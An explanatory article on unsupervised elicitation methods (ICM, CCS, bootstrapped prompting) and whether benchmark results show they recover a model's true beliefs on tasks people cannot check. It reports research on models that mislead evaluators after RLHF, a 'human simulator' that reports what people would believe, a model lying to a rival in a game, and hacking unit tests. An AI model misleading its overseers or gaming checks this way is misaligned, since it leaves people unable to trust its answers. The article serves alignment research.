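# Validating unsupervised elicitation on tasks beyond human ability to check

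## How a model can be trained on its own answers

Unsupervised elicitation is a family of methods for getting a language model to report what it knows without showing it any correct answers. The model labels a set of questions itself, a procedure keeps the labels that are consistent with one another, and developers train the model on those labels or put them in its prompt as examples. The methods are meant for tasks whose answers no person can reliably check, so nobody can supply correct answers for ordinary training or testing. This makes it hard to find out whether the methods work on those tasks.

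### Pretrained models and labels

A pretrained model, or base model, is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Given "The capital of France is", it continues with "Paris". If the text is only a question, the model may answer it or continue with similar questions, since both are common in its training text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

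Much of post-training uses labels, which are the answers attached to examples. *The New Associationism* (2026) gives the usual illustration, a collection of images each marked "cat" or "non-cat". Training compares the system's output for an image with the label and adjusts the system's parameters to reduce the difference. Labels don't have to come from people. In pretraining, the label is the next word in the text. Unsupervised elicitation is further removed from human annotation, because the data contains no labels and a computation has to construct them.

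People have mostly supplied the labels for training assistants, either by writing good answers or by rating the model's answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat human misconceptions, and that a model trained to please raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. They argue that a bigger model would probably not fix this, because the problem is what the training rewards.

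In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well with a second model that imitates human ratings. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and they could see the model's argument for one of the answers. After one version of RLHF, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, though the model had barely improved at the task. On a programming task, where evaluators had ten minutes per program, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

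These evaluators would presumably have done better with an afternoon instead of three minutes. The experiment relies on three to five people having already settled the right answer to each question without a time limit. Such an answer is called a gold label, meaning a label that counts as correct when someone scores a method. Some gold labels deserve more trust than others, since some rest on a calculation anyone can repeat and others on a majority vote among four people.

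A task is checkable if people can obtain trustworthy gold labels for it, and uncheckable otherwise. School arithmetic is checkable, but AI safety research often isn't. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing this research may produce arguments that humans cannot evaluate. It singles out tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Giving evaluators more time would not produce gold labels for such tasks.

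### Truth, belief and what people would say

Elicitation means getting a model to give its best answer on a task it can already do, as opposed to teaching it something new. The difference is hard to observe. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look the same before training, and that accuracy can rise with training in both cases. The type of training doesn't reliably show which one has occurred either. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning sometimes only amplifies behaviour it could already produce.

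Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much information a model absorbs from its training labels. They go through the labels in order and, before training on each one, record how many bits the model needs to encode it. Labels the model gave a lower probability take more bits. They then subtract from the total the bits the trained model would need to encode the labels of the same number of new examples. The difference is the information that training moved from the data into the model. Teaching a new ability takes more information than unlocking a hidden one, which may take very little data. The measure requires correct labels for the new examples, however, so it can't be used directly on tasks whose answers people can't check.

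An unsupervised method uses no outside answers, so it is roughly limited to recovering what the model already contains. It might recover the truth, what the model believes, or what people would say. "Believes" is shorthand for information in the model's internal state that its predictions depend on.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example in which the candidates differ. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera so that the picture does not change. The diamond is gone, but a person looking at the picture would say that it is safe. To predict the picture correctly, the system must somehow represent the rigged camera in its internal state.

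The system is then trained to answer questions about the vault, using only cases that people understand completely. It could learn to translate its internal state into words, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the video would conclude and report that. Christiano and colleagues call a system that does the second a human simulator. Both methods give the same answers on the training cases, so training does not favour the honest one. If the people who wrote the labels made mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

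The model's belief can also be false. Elicitation does not correct false beliefs, so even a perfect method would produce the wrong answer.

Dropping human labels removes the direct pressure to copy human errors, which is much of the appeal of unsupervised methods, but it does not remove the human simulator. A base model learned from human writing, and representing what people think helps it predict what they write. Some human beliefs are consistent and prominent but wrong. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect such techniques to draw superhuman knowledge out of very powerful models.

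### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) introduced the best-known recent method, internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM starts with a set of unlabelled examples. One example in the paper is a school problem about boxes of pencils, followed by a proposed solution and the words "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". ICM searches for a good set of labels for all the examples, and it scores the set as a whole rather than each label individually.

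Most of the score comes from mutual predictability. Leave one example out, put all the others into the prompt with their labels, and read off the probability that the base model gives to the label of the missing one. Repeat this for every example and add the logarithms:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples in D)

D is the labelled set, xᵢ an example, yᵢ its label and p the model's probability. The logarithm is zero when the model is certain of the label and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. P(D) is therefore high when the model can confidently infer each label from the rest, which happens when all the labels follow one rule that the model recognizes. The hope is that the rule will be "true if the arithmetic is right".

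Labelling every example "True" also scores high on mutual predictability, even though such labels carry no information. If every example in the prompt is labelled "True", the model can easily guess "True" for the next one, whatever it contains. When Wen and colleagues ran the search on mutual predictability alone, it almost always ended this way on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies to rank for helpfulness and harmlessness, but rarely on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

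To block such labellings, ICM counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

Here c is 1 if the labels of the two examples clash and 0 if they do not. The paper describes c as checking that labels are consistent, but the formula only makes sense if c marks the clashes. The rules for consistency are that two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be true, and that if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A. Read literally, the maths rule prevents labelling every answer "True" but allows labelling every answer "False". A person has to write these rules and describe the task, so the method is unsupervised only in the sense that nobody supplies answers.

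The combined score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability against contradiction. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

Their own illustration has four statements:

- x₁: lying is more harmless than honesty
- x₂: honesty is more harmless than lying
- x₃: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code
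- x₄: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing the check without doing the job. Four statements can be labeled true or false in sixteen ways, but the paper takes the comparison rule to require opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four. Two of these mix their standards, for instance by preferring honesty to lying but hacking the tests to writing correct code, and no single idea of harmlessness makes their labels predictable from each other. The other two are False, True, False, True and its exact reverse. Logical consistency can't rule out either one, because reversing every label creates no contradiction. The model's understanding of the word "harmless" decides between them by making "True" the more likely label for x₂ and x₄.

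The table applies the formula, with α = 50, to invented probabilities. For simplicity, all four labels within a labelling have the same probability.

| Labels for x₁ to x₄ | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183 |
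| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

Among the labellings that obey the rule, the sensible one scores highest by a wide margin. But labelling everything "True" scores higher still, despite two contradictions, each of which the double sum counts twice. With α at 50, a small gain in predictability outweighs the penalty for a contradiction. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that maximizing U(D) alone still left many inconsistent labels, which they added a separate step to repair.

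The repair step takes a pair of examples whose labels conflict, lists the label combinations that satisfy the rule, and picks the one that gives the highest U(D). In the table, this excludes the last row.

It remains to search for a good labelling, since trying every possibility is out of the question for a thousand examples. ICM builds the set up gradually:

1. Pick a few examples, typically eight, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
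2. Pick another example. It may already have a label, which gives the search a chance to correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled examples that share a logical rule with labelled ones get priority.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current set.
4. Repair any contradictions the new label causes.
5. Compare the new U(D) with the old. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell, keep the change only with some probability, which is smaller for bigger falls and shrinks as the search goes on.

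The search starts with eight randomly labeled examples. With no examples, the model has too little context to understand the task and performs close to chance. If every example starts with a random label, the search often gets stuck on a poor set of labels. Eight examples are enough to show the model what the questions look like and what form an answer takes, and few enough that later steps can outweigh the wrong labels.

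The order of steps 4 and 5 matters when a correct new label contradicts a wrong one already in the set. Because the algorithm repairs contradictions before scoring, it can change the old label. If it scored first, the contradiction would count against the new label.

Step 5 borrows from simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts bad moves early on to avoid settling too soon. The search needs this because every logarithm in P(D) is zero or negative, so adding an example lowers the score unless it makes the other labels easier to predict or removes a contradiction. At α = 50, a new label with a probability of 90% lowers the score by about 5 points. With the paper's settings and natural logarithms, the search accepts a 5-point drop about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time by the thousandth. Raising α makes these drops larger, so a large α can make the search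 reject nearly everything.

When the search ends, developers continue training the base model on the labels (fine-tuning) or put them in its prompt. In their main tests, Wen and colleagues found that this worked about as well as using gold labels on two of three benchmarks. For long documents, which do not fit into one prompt, they instead split the data into parts, train a model on all but one, have it relabel the part left out, and repeat. Within each group of logically linked examples, the label the model is most confident in then overrides the rest.

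### Two simpler methods

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, is an older method that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) instead of its written answers. Burns and colleagues turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average difference between "Yes" and "No" statements so that the search doesn't just separate statements by their final word. Then they look for a direction in the space of activations along which the two statements in each pair fall clearly on opposite sides. The search does not determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires gold labels, though they also describe a way to choose without them in principle.

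Bootstrapped few-shot prompting is closer to ICM and needs much less computation. Few-shot prompting means putting some worked examples in the prompt before the question. Shrivastava and colleagues used the bootstrapped version to study which parts of ICM matter. They first ask the base model to label a random batch without any examples. They then put eight of the labelled items, four "True" and four "False", in the prompt while the model labels a fresh batch. Items from that batch become the examples in a longer prompt, which holds up to 128. The aim is for each round of labels to be a little more accurate than the one before. An optional step applies the logical rules between rounds. The procedure doesn't calculate mutual predictability, but mutual predictability may still rise because each new label depends on earlier ones.

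Bootstrapping takes much less computation than ICM. ICM reruns the model on every labelled example each time it evaluates a change, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples. Using ICM with a 70-billion-parameter model, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models as related ways of making a model's answers jointly probable under the pretrained model. Its main theorem is that such self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. This assumption is reasonable for school arithmetic, but for questions beyond human ability, whether it holds is close to what we want to find out.

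### Where the score goes missing

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) evaluate these methods in the usual way, by hiding the gold labels during training and then using them to mark the results. They note that real tasks beyond human ability would have no gold labels. An unsupervised method mostly saves labour when gold labels exist, because developers could have trained on them instead. It could be very valuable on tasks without gold labels, where the main alternative is to train on easier questions and hope that the skill carries over, but nobody can mark its answers on those tasks.

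U(D) can be computed even on uncheckable tasks, but it cannot replace the missing marks. It measures how well the labels fit together according to the model, and a human simulator's labels might fit together just as well as true ones.

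## What tests with known answers have shown

On benchmarks with gold labels, training on ICM's labels has worked almost as well as training on the gold labels. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three benchmarks, turning each into a set of true-or-false judgements. On GSM8K the model judges whether a proposed solution to a school maths problem is right, on TruthfulQA it judges proposed answers, and on Alpaca it judges which of two replies is better. ICM labelled about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples per benchmark. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on these labels and measured its accuracy on separate test examples. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two.

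The table gives accuracy in percent for CCS and for models trained on different labels. The last row is for a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man.

| Task | ICM labels | Gold labels | Human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
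| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | – |

ICM scored about one point below gold labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a gap hardly larger than the variation between runs. Without any training, the base models had scored 48% and 60%. On Alpaca, ICM beat the human labels in the training set by 2.5 points, but those labels record only one annotator's choice for each pair. The gold labels for the Alpaca test came from a majority vote among four people. Even on GSM8K, marking involved some judgement, because a Claude model checked each solution's intermediate steps against those supplied with the benchmark.

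GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model whose training included human feedback, labelled each example ten times. Llama models trained on its majority answers did worse than those trained on ICM's labels. The gap was widest on TruthfulQA, where ICM's consistency rules revealed part of the answer, as explained below.

Wen and colleagues at first thought the results looked too good to be true. They reran the search on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on a different base model. To test whether the models could simply perform well despite wrong labels, they corrupted labels at random until these were exactly as accurate as ICM's, and put each set in a prompt. ICM's labels worked substantially better. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because these labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, a coherent set of wrong labels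 might also be easy to learn.

ICM can only find a concept that the model already connects with the task. To show this, the researchers generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and labeled that one better. They asked Llama only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, as expected, since nothing in the prompt or ordinary ideas about good poetry points to the sun. The gold labels made this failure obvious. Without them, a developer would have had only ICM's labels, which might well have been coherent but based on some other idea of a good poem.

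### Guessing an author's gender

These benchmarks are all within human ability, but Wen and colleagues also tested a task at which models far outperform people. They took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. Five hired annotators, all native speakers with long experience of reading and writing, were right on 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of 48 training pairs. ICM and gold labels both gave about 80% accuracy, while using the annotators' labels as examples in the prompt gave much lower accuracy.

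This task is hard for people to judge, but anyone with the dataset can check the answers against the gender each blogger stated. Open questions in AI safety have no such gold labels.

The result counts against the simple worry that the model reports what the annotators would guess, since such a model should have scored near 60%. But 60% is better than chance, so people's ideas about how men and women write seem to be weakly predictive. A task on which most people confidently believe something false would be a harder test.

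The improvement may also be smaller than it looked. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the base model without any examples and about 78% with gold labels. The ICM paper had reported about 65% for the base model without examples. Shrivastava and colleagues don't know why their figure differs, though the prompt format may be part of the reason. In their measurements, the base model without examples was only about 3 points below gold labels, and one round of bootstrapping closed that gap.

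### Training an assistant

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train general assistants, which requires a reward model to score the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. In the first version of their paper, they used ICM to label 6,000 pairs of replies and trained an initial reward model on them. That model labelled the rest of a collection of nearly 400,000 pairs, and they trained the final reward model on the whole collection. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

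Each reward model was then used to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with the human-supervised one. Both were far weaker than the Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic released, which was trained for much longer on much more data and won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

The revised paper used the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, with more mixed results. The assistant trained with ICM did better than the one trained with human supervision on chat and safety, but worse on maths and code. Tests of the reward models fit this pattern. With 5,000 training pairs each, ICM was slightly ahead of human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku but behind them on average with Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on two difficult parts of RewardBench, one on chat and one on maths, but Sonnet trained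 on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The researchers' explanation is that good outside labels can teach the model something new.

ICM did have a clear advantage where human labels were scarce. With Sonnet, 5,000 ICM-labelled pairs beat 512 human-labelled pairs by 6% on average.

A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the assistants' answers. It presumably learned largely from human ratings, in which case it would tend to miss the errors that human raters miss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ICM can replace much human labelling in ordinary assistant training, but it provides little evidence about answers that people cannot judge.

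### How much simpler methods achieve

ICM's elaborate search doesn't seem necessary for much of its success. Shrivastava and colleagues identified five things that might make ICM work: showing the model examples at all, reusing its predictions as new examples, preferring its confident predictions, enforcing logical consistency, and mutual predictability. They built simple methods from combinations that left out mutual predictability and compared them with gold labels on the same datasets.

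On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one point of that achieved with gold-labelled examples. On GSM8K, accuracy reached at most about 61% with random labels but kept rising to about 68% with gold labels. Two rounds of bootstrapping recovered much of that difference. For fine-tuning, the researchers had the base model label the training data without any examples, corrected the labels that broke a logical rule, and trained on the result. This nearly matched training on gold labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. Choosing the most confident predictions added little after several rounds.

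Some of the original gap between the base models and gold labels came from a stray space at the end of the prompt. Llama models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word. If the prompt is "The capital of France is" followed by an extra space, the model tends to continue with a number, because a separate space is rare except before numbers. Removing the space improved the base model's results a little, and improved results from prompts with randomly labelled examples more. Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM's scores from the original paper, where the prompt still had the space, so their comparison may be somewhat unfair to ICM.

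The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing from larger training sets. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many gold-labelled examples as the ICM experiments used, and fine-tuning on all of them raised accuracy by about 10 points. Some of the unsupervised methods instead collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the larger sets. Labelling the data once, instead of relabelling it during training, prevented the collapse but did not produce the improvement seen with gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. Matching gold labels on fewer than 3,000 examples is therefore a modest achievement, since training on more gold labels raises accuracy much further.

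They also failed to reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. The original researchers confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and others reported similar trouble. These results suggest that the search is fragile, though they don't show that the published numbers are wrong.

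### Moral judgements and group opinions

ICM had more success on moral questions in 2026, when Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied it to four open-weight models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model on 2,024 judgements from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". Fine-tuning on these labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels. The comparison is imperfect because the paper describes the human-label runs as starting from chat models, whereas the ICM runs started from base models.

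On a second benchmark, ETHICS, the results depended on the type of moral judgement. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 65% to 86% on commonsense judgements, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian ones, where the model picks the more pleasant of two situations. The 70B model reached 82% on the utilitarian questions.

The gold labels here record what crowds of annotators thought. A human simulator that predicted those annotators perfectly would get full marks, so the tests can't distinguish it from a model that reports its own moral beliefs.

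Alizadeh and colleagues also measured social bias, using statements that people of various groups have, or should have, certain human rights. ICM made errors on 4.1% of the statements, compared with 12.0% for the base models and 9.9% for the chat models. But the test measures how consistently a model affirms these rights, so a model that labelled every statement "True" would make no errors. Mutual predictability alone rewards that labelling. The low error rate is therefore weak evidence of moral understanding unless something rules out uniform labelling as the cause.

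In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to infer the opinions of particular groups, such as Nigerians or US Republicans. The inferred answers were then used as examples in a chat model's prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM scored 71.7% on questions about national opinion, compared with 71.2% for gold labels, and 81.9% on questions about US political groups, compared with 81.0% for gold labels. On a test of which reply a certain type of user would prefer, ICM scored 78.7% and gold labels scored 79.2%. In the two opinion surveys, the gold label is the group's most common answer, so the task is only to predict what people would say. ICM's success fits the view that it is good at drawing out whatever pattern the model associates with the prompt, including human opinion.

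This study repeated the comparison with labels that were equally accurate but less coherent. The less coherent labels did about eight points worse on both opinion surveys, and on the national survey they did no better than giving no examples. This supports Wen and colleagues' earlier finding, although Feng is an author of both papers.

ICM made the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, worse on three of four datasets. On national opinions, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama fully matched the gain from gold labels, and the other models recovered roughly half to two-thirds of it. Even Llama did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it got worse for Brazil.

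### Where labels enter a label-free test

Even when a method trains without labels, the people testing it may use labels to make other decisions. Lao (2026), in *Position*, describes a similar problem in computer vision, where "unsupervised" systems depend on human choices about which images to collect and how to frame them. Lao asks researchers to state which parts of a system are label-free. Pretraining text also gives language models human guidance, so *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* calls the search in ICM unsupervised but the whole training process semi-supervised.

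A few human labels can raise accuracy substantially. Mahbub and colleagues gave ICM four human answers for Nigeria, on questions where its own labels were least certain, and accuracy rose by more than 30 points to 70%. Some of that rise may be luck, because they picked Nigeria for being among the worst performers. But with four human answers to randomly chosen questions, accuracy was only 42%.

Canavan and colleagues filtered GSM8K so that every question had one correct and one incorrect solution, which required knowing which solution was correct. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, notes that writing a pair such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" also requires knowing the answer. On a task they cannot check, developers could pair a claim with its negation, since exactly one of them is true if the claim has a definite answer. However, they could not ensure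 that one of two proposed solutions is correct, or that a set of claims is half true and half false.

**Consistency groups.** TruthfulQA has several proposed answers to each question. The ICM experiments treated labels as consistent if answers with the same gold label received the same label and answers with different gold labels received different ones. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that this rule reveals to the model which answers share a gold label. Five answers can be labelled true or false in 32 ways, but only two obey the rule: the correct labelling and its reverse. If the model is confident about one answer, the rule determines the other four.

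The rule helps even when the model isn't sure about any of the five. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being right about each, independently and with equal confidence. Choosing the permitted labelling that agrees with most of its guesses would raise its accuracy to about 84%.

One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its country's government, and all the proposed answers have the same gold label. They name different cities, so they cannot all be true. This may lead the model to label them all "False", even if it cannot identify the right city.

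The leak probably explains only part of the TruthfulQA result, because Wen and colleagues found that ICM did only moderately worse there without the consistency rule. Nobody could construct these groups for an uncheckable task, since they depend on the gold labels. Rules based only on the form of the answers, such as ICM's rule for maths problems with two different answers, could still be used.

A probe such as CCS does not determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns et al., Wen et al. and Canavan et al. all chose the end that gave the better score, so a probe that was wrong about 90% of claims would count as 90% accurate.

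Vicidomini shows that a related method needs a label only to choose the sign of the direction it finds. For each pair, the method subtracts the activations for one statement from those for the other to get a difference d. It then finds the main direction from the sum of the products d dᵀ. Swapping "true" and "false" within a pair turns d into −d, but (−d)(−d)ᵀ = d dᵀ, so the direction stays the same.

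On an uncheckable task, developers could use a few easy facts to decide which end of a direction means "true", but the sign might reverse on other material. Vicidomini took a direction found from affirmative statements and tested it on negated ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, was 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Guessing would give 0.5, and a score of 0.079 means the probe ranked the false statement higher about 92% of the time. ICM avoids this particular problem because it uses the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned.

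CCS is a probe that reads the activations from one of the model's layers, and its accuracy depends on which layer is used. When Wen and colleagues compared CCS with ICM, they reported the accuracy of CCS at its best layer. This favoured CCS, so it can't explain ICM's lead. Canavan and colleagues used the layer at which CCS did best on the ordinary version of GSM8K.

Vicidomini measured how much choosing the best layer can inflate a score. Using 45 pairs of statements, Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels, reran the whole procedure and kept the best layer. Over 200 repetitions, these meaningless labels gave an average AUROC of 0.588. The real labels gave 0.938, so selection explains little of that result, but it could account for much of a weaker one.

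Developers can avoid this on an uncheckable task by fixing the layer in advance. They can guess, and accept a worse layer if they guess badly, or choose it on a checkable task and hope that the same layer works. Repeated runs raise the same difficulty, because without labels it is hard to know which runs to discard. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) trained CCS from 30 random starting points on nine datasets and found that it does not reliably reach a good probe on all of them.

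The failed reproduction on Alpaca would have looked like a success if Shrivastava and colleagues had stopped it at its peak accuracy of 75%. They did not report that figure as their result because finding the peak requires gold labels. On a task people can't check, developers could choose a stopping point beforehand or use ICM's own score, U(D). But adding an example usually lowers U(D), so using it would favour stopping early whatever the accuracy. The score is better suited to comparing complete labellings of the same examples. Mahbub and colleagues used it this way, running the search from several random starting points and keeping the labelling with the highest score. This requires no gold labels, but the score measures coherence, so the highest-scoring labelling may not be the most accurate.

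Wen and colleagues used no validation data when they adjusted α, the weight ICM gives to mutual predictability. But they also report that a large α usually gives better labels and that starting with eight examples works well, which they could only have learned by measuring accuracy. Anyone using ICM on an uncheckable task can keep these settings without new labels, but couldn't check whether a different α would have given better answers.

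## What a passed test can and cannot show

Developers who use an unsupervised method on an uncheckable task have to rely on how it did elsewhere. The argument from a good test score to trustworthy answers on such a task has five premises:

1. The method scores well on checkable tasks.
2. The score is not an artefact of the way researchers built the test.
3. The method scores well because it finds what the model believes to be true.
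4. It also finds what the model believes on uncheckable tasks (the transfer assumption).
5. The model's beliefs about those tasks are accurate.

Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be about 59% sure that all five are true. If a premise is false, the answers could still be right, but the test score would be a poor reason to think so.

A rival explanation is any other account of why the method scored well. Three of them matter most:

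- The method reports human or expert opinion, which was right on the test questions.
- It tracks another salient feature, a property that the model represents strongly and that happened to match truth in the test.
- The test leaked its answers.

### Whether the score is real

Several researchers had trouble reproducing ICM, which casts some doubt on its published scores. But simpler label-free methods also came close to the performance of gold labels. In tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, bootstrapping combined with logical consistency closed 83–100% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many gold-labelled examples, depending on the dataset.

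Examples with random labels already closed 53–93% of the same gap. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so much of the improvement must come from showing the model what the task looks like. A high score on these benchmarks therefore reflects real improvement, but is fairly easy to get.

Leaks are a more serious objection. The consistency rule for TruthfulQA revealed part of the answers. Pretraining may have revealed more, because GSM8K and TruthfulQA are public and their questions and answers may be in the pretraining text. Wen and colleagues could not check this without access to Llama's pretraining text, but they give several reasons not to worry much. The base models score close to chance without examples, and the experiments turn the original questions into true-or-false judgements. The paper also cites evidence that training with random rewards raises benchmark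 scores for Qwen models, but not for Llama models, and that rise suggests leaked data in Qwen's case.

The first two reasons are weak. Elicitation assumes that a base model may contain knowledge that plain questions don't bring out, and memorised answers could be part of that knowledge. Changing the format doesn't help much either, since a model that has memorised the answer to a maths problem can use it to judge a proposed solution. Wen and colleagues' best example is their assistant's training data, which was not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining text. That makes a leak unlikely, but the standard for correct labels was largely human preference, so the method could have succeeded by reproducing human opinion.

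Memorised answers matter because they would raise a model's scores only on checkable tasks. Nobody has published reliable answers to uncheckable questions.

### Human opinion and the model's beliefs

Even if the score is genuine, the method may have found something other than the model's beliefs. One possibility that is especially hard to rule out is that it found what humans would believe. This concern goes back to the vault example of Christiano and colleagues, in which an honest system and a human simulator give different answers only when something happens that a person watching would miss.

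Christiano and colleagues present this as a counterexample, not a forecast. They look for any plausible situation in which a training method would fail. They also think honesty could plausibly carry over to harder cases, because to predict the video the system must already understand what is happening.

Unsupervised elicitation trains without human answers, but testing it still relies on them. Gold labels mostly exist for questions that people can answer, and on those questions a method that reports expert opinion scores about as well as one that reports true beliefs.

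*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading such a test can be, using a small game in which a language model must report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes on the model's activations during conversations with the ally, where the true bit always matches the answer the game requires, whereas with the rival the two are always opposite. One model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, lied to the rival every time. In those conversations, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the true bit, so the information was still in the activations.

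In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes had perfect accuracy on held-out conversations with the ally. On the same conversations with the rival, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Testing the probes on more ally conversations, however many, would not have revealed this difference.

These probes learned from labels, and the prompt stated the secret bit, so this wasn't a test of unsupervised elicitation. But any test where truth and opinion agree has the same problem, because only questions where they disagree can show which one a method reports.

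### Why consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues had a reason to expect CCS to find truth. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and they argued that few other features in a language model behave this way. They built this property into the loss, the number that CCS tries to make as small as possible. For each question, the probe gives a probability p(x⁺) that the statement answering "Yes" is true and a probability p(x⁻) that the statement answering "No" is true. The loss over n questions is

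L = (1/n) Σᵢ { [p(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − p(xᵢ⁻))]² + min[p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)]² }

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would let the probe answer 0.5 to everything. The second term, for confidence, penalizes this because it is small only when at least one probability is close to zero. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss for that question is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25.

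Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Choose any feature h, for instance whether the question mentions an animal. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Let the probe give probability h to the "Yes" statement and 1 − h to the "No" statement.
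3. These add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero.
4. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too.
5. Both terms are squares and can't be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss.

A probe that answers "Yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "No" to all others has the same loss as a probe that answers every question correctly. The first probe correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether cats are mammals, but wrongly answers "No" when asked whether Paris is in France.

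Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that also covers less confident probes. Any probe can be reversed on some of the questions by replacing both probabilities p with 1 − p. The difference inside the consistency term then changes sign, so its square stays the same. The original confidence term rewarded probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this imbalance, and the reversal doesn't change the corrected term either. Choosing which questions to reverse can therefore turn a probe into any other classifier of the questions without changing its loss.

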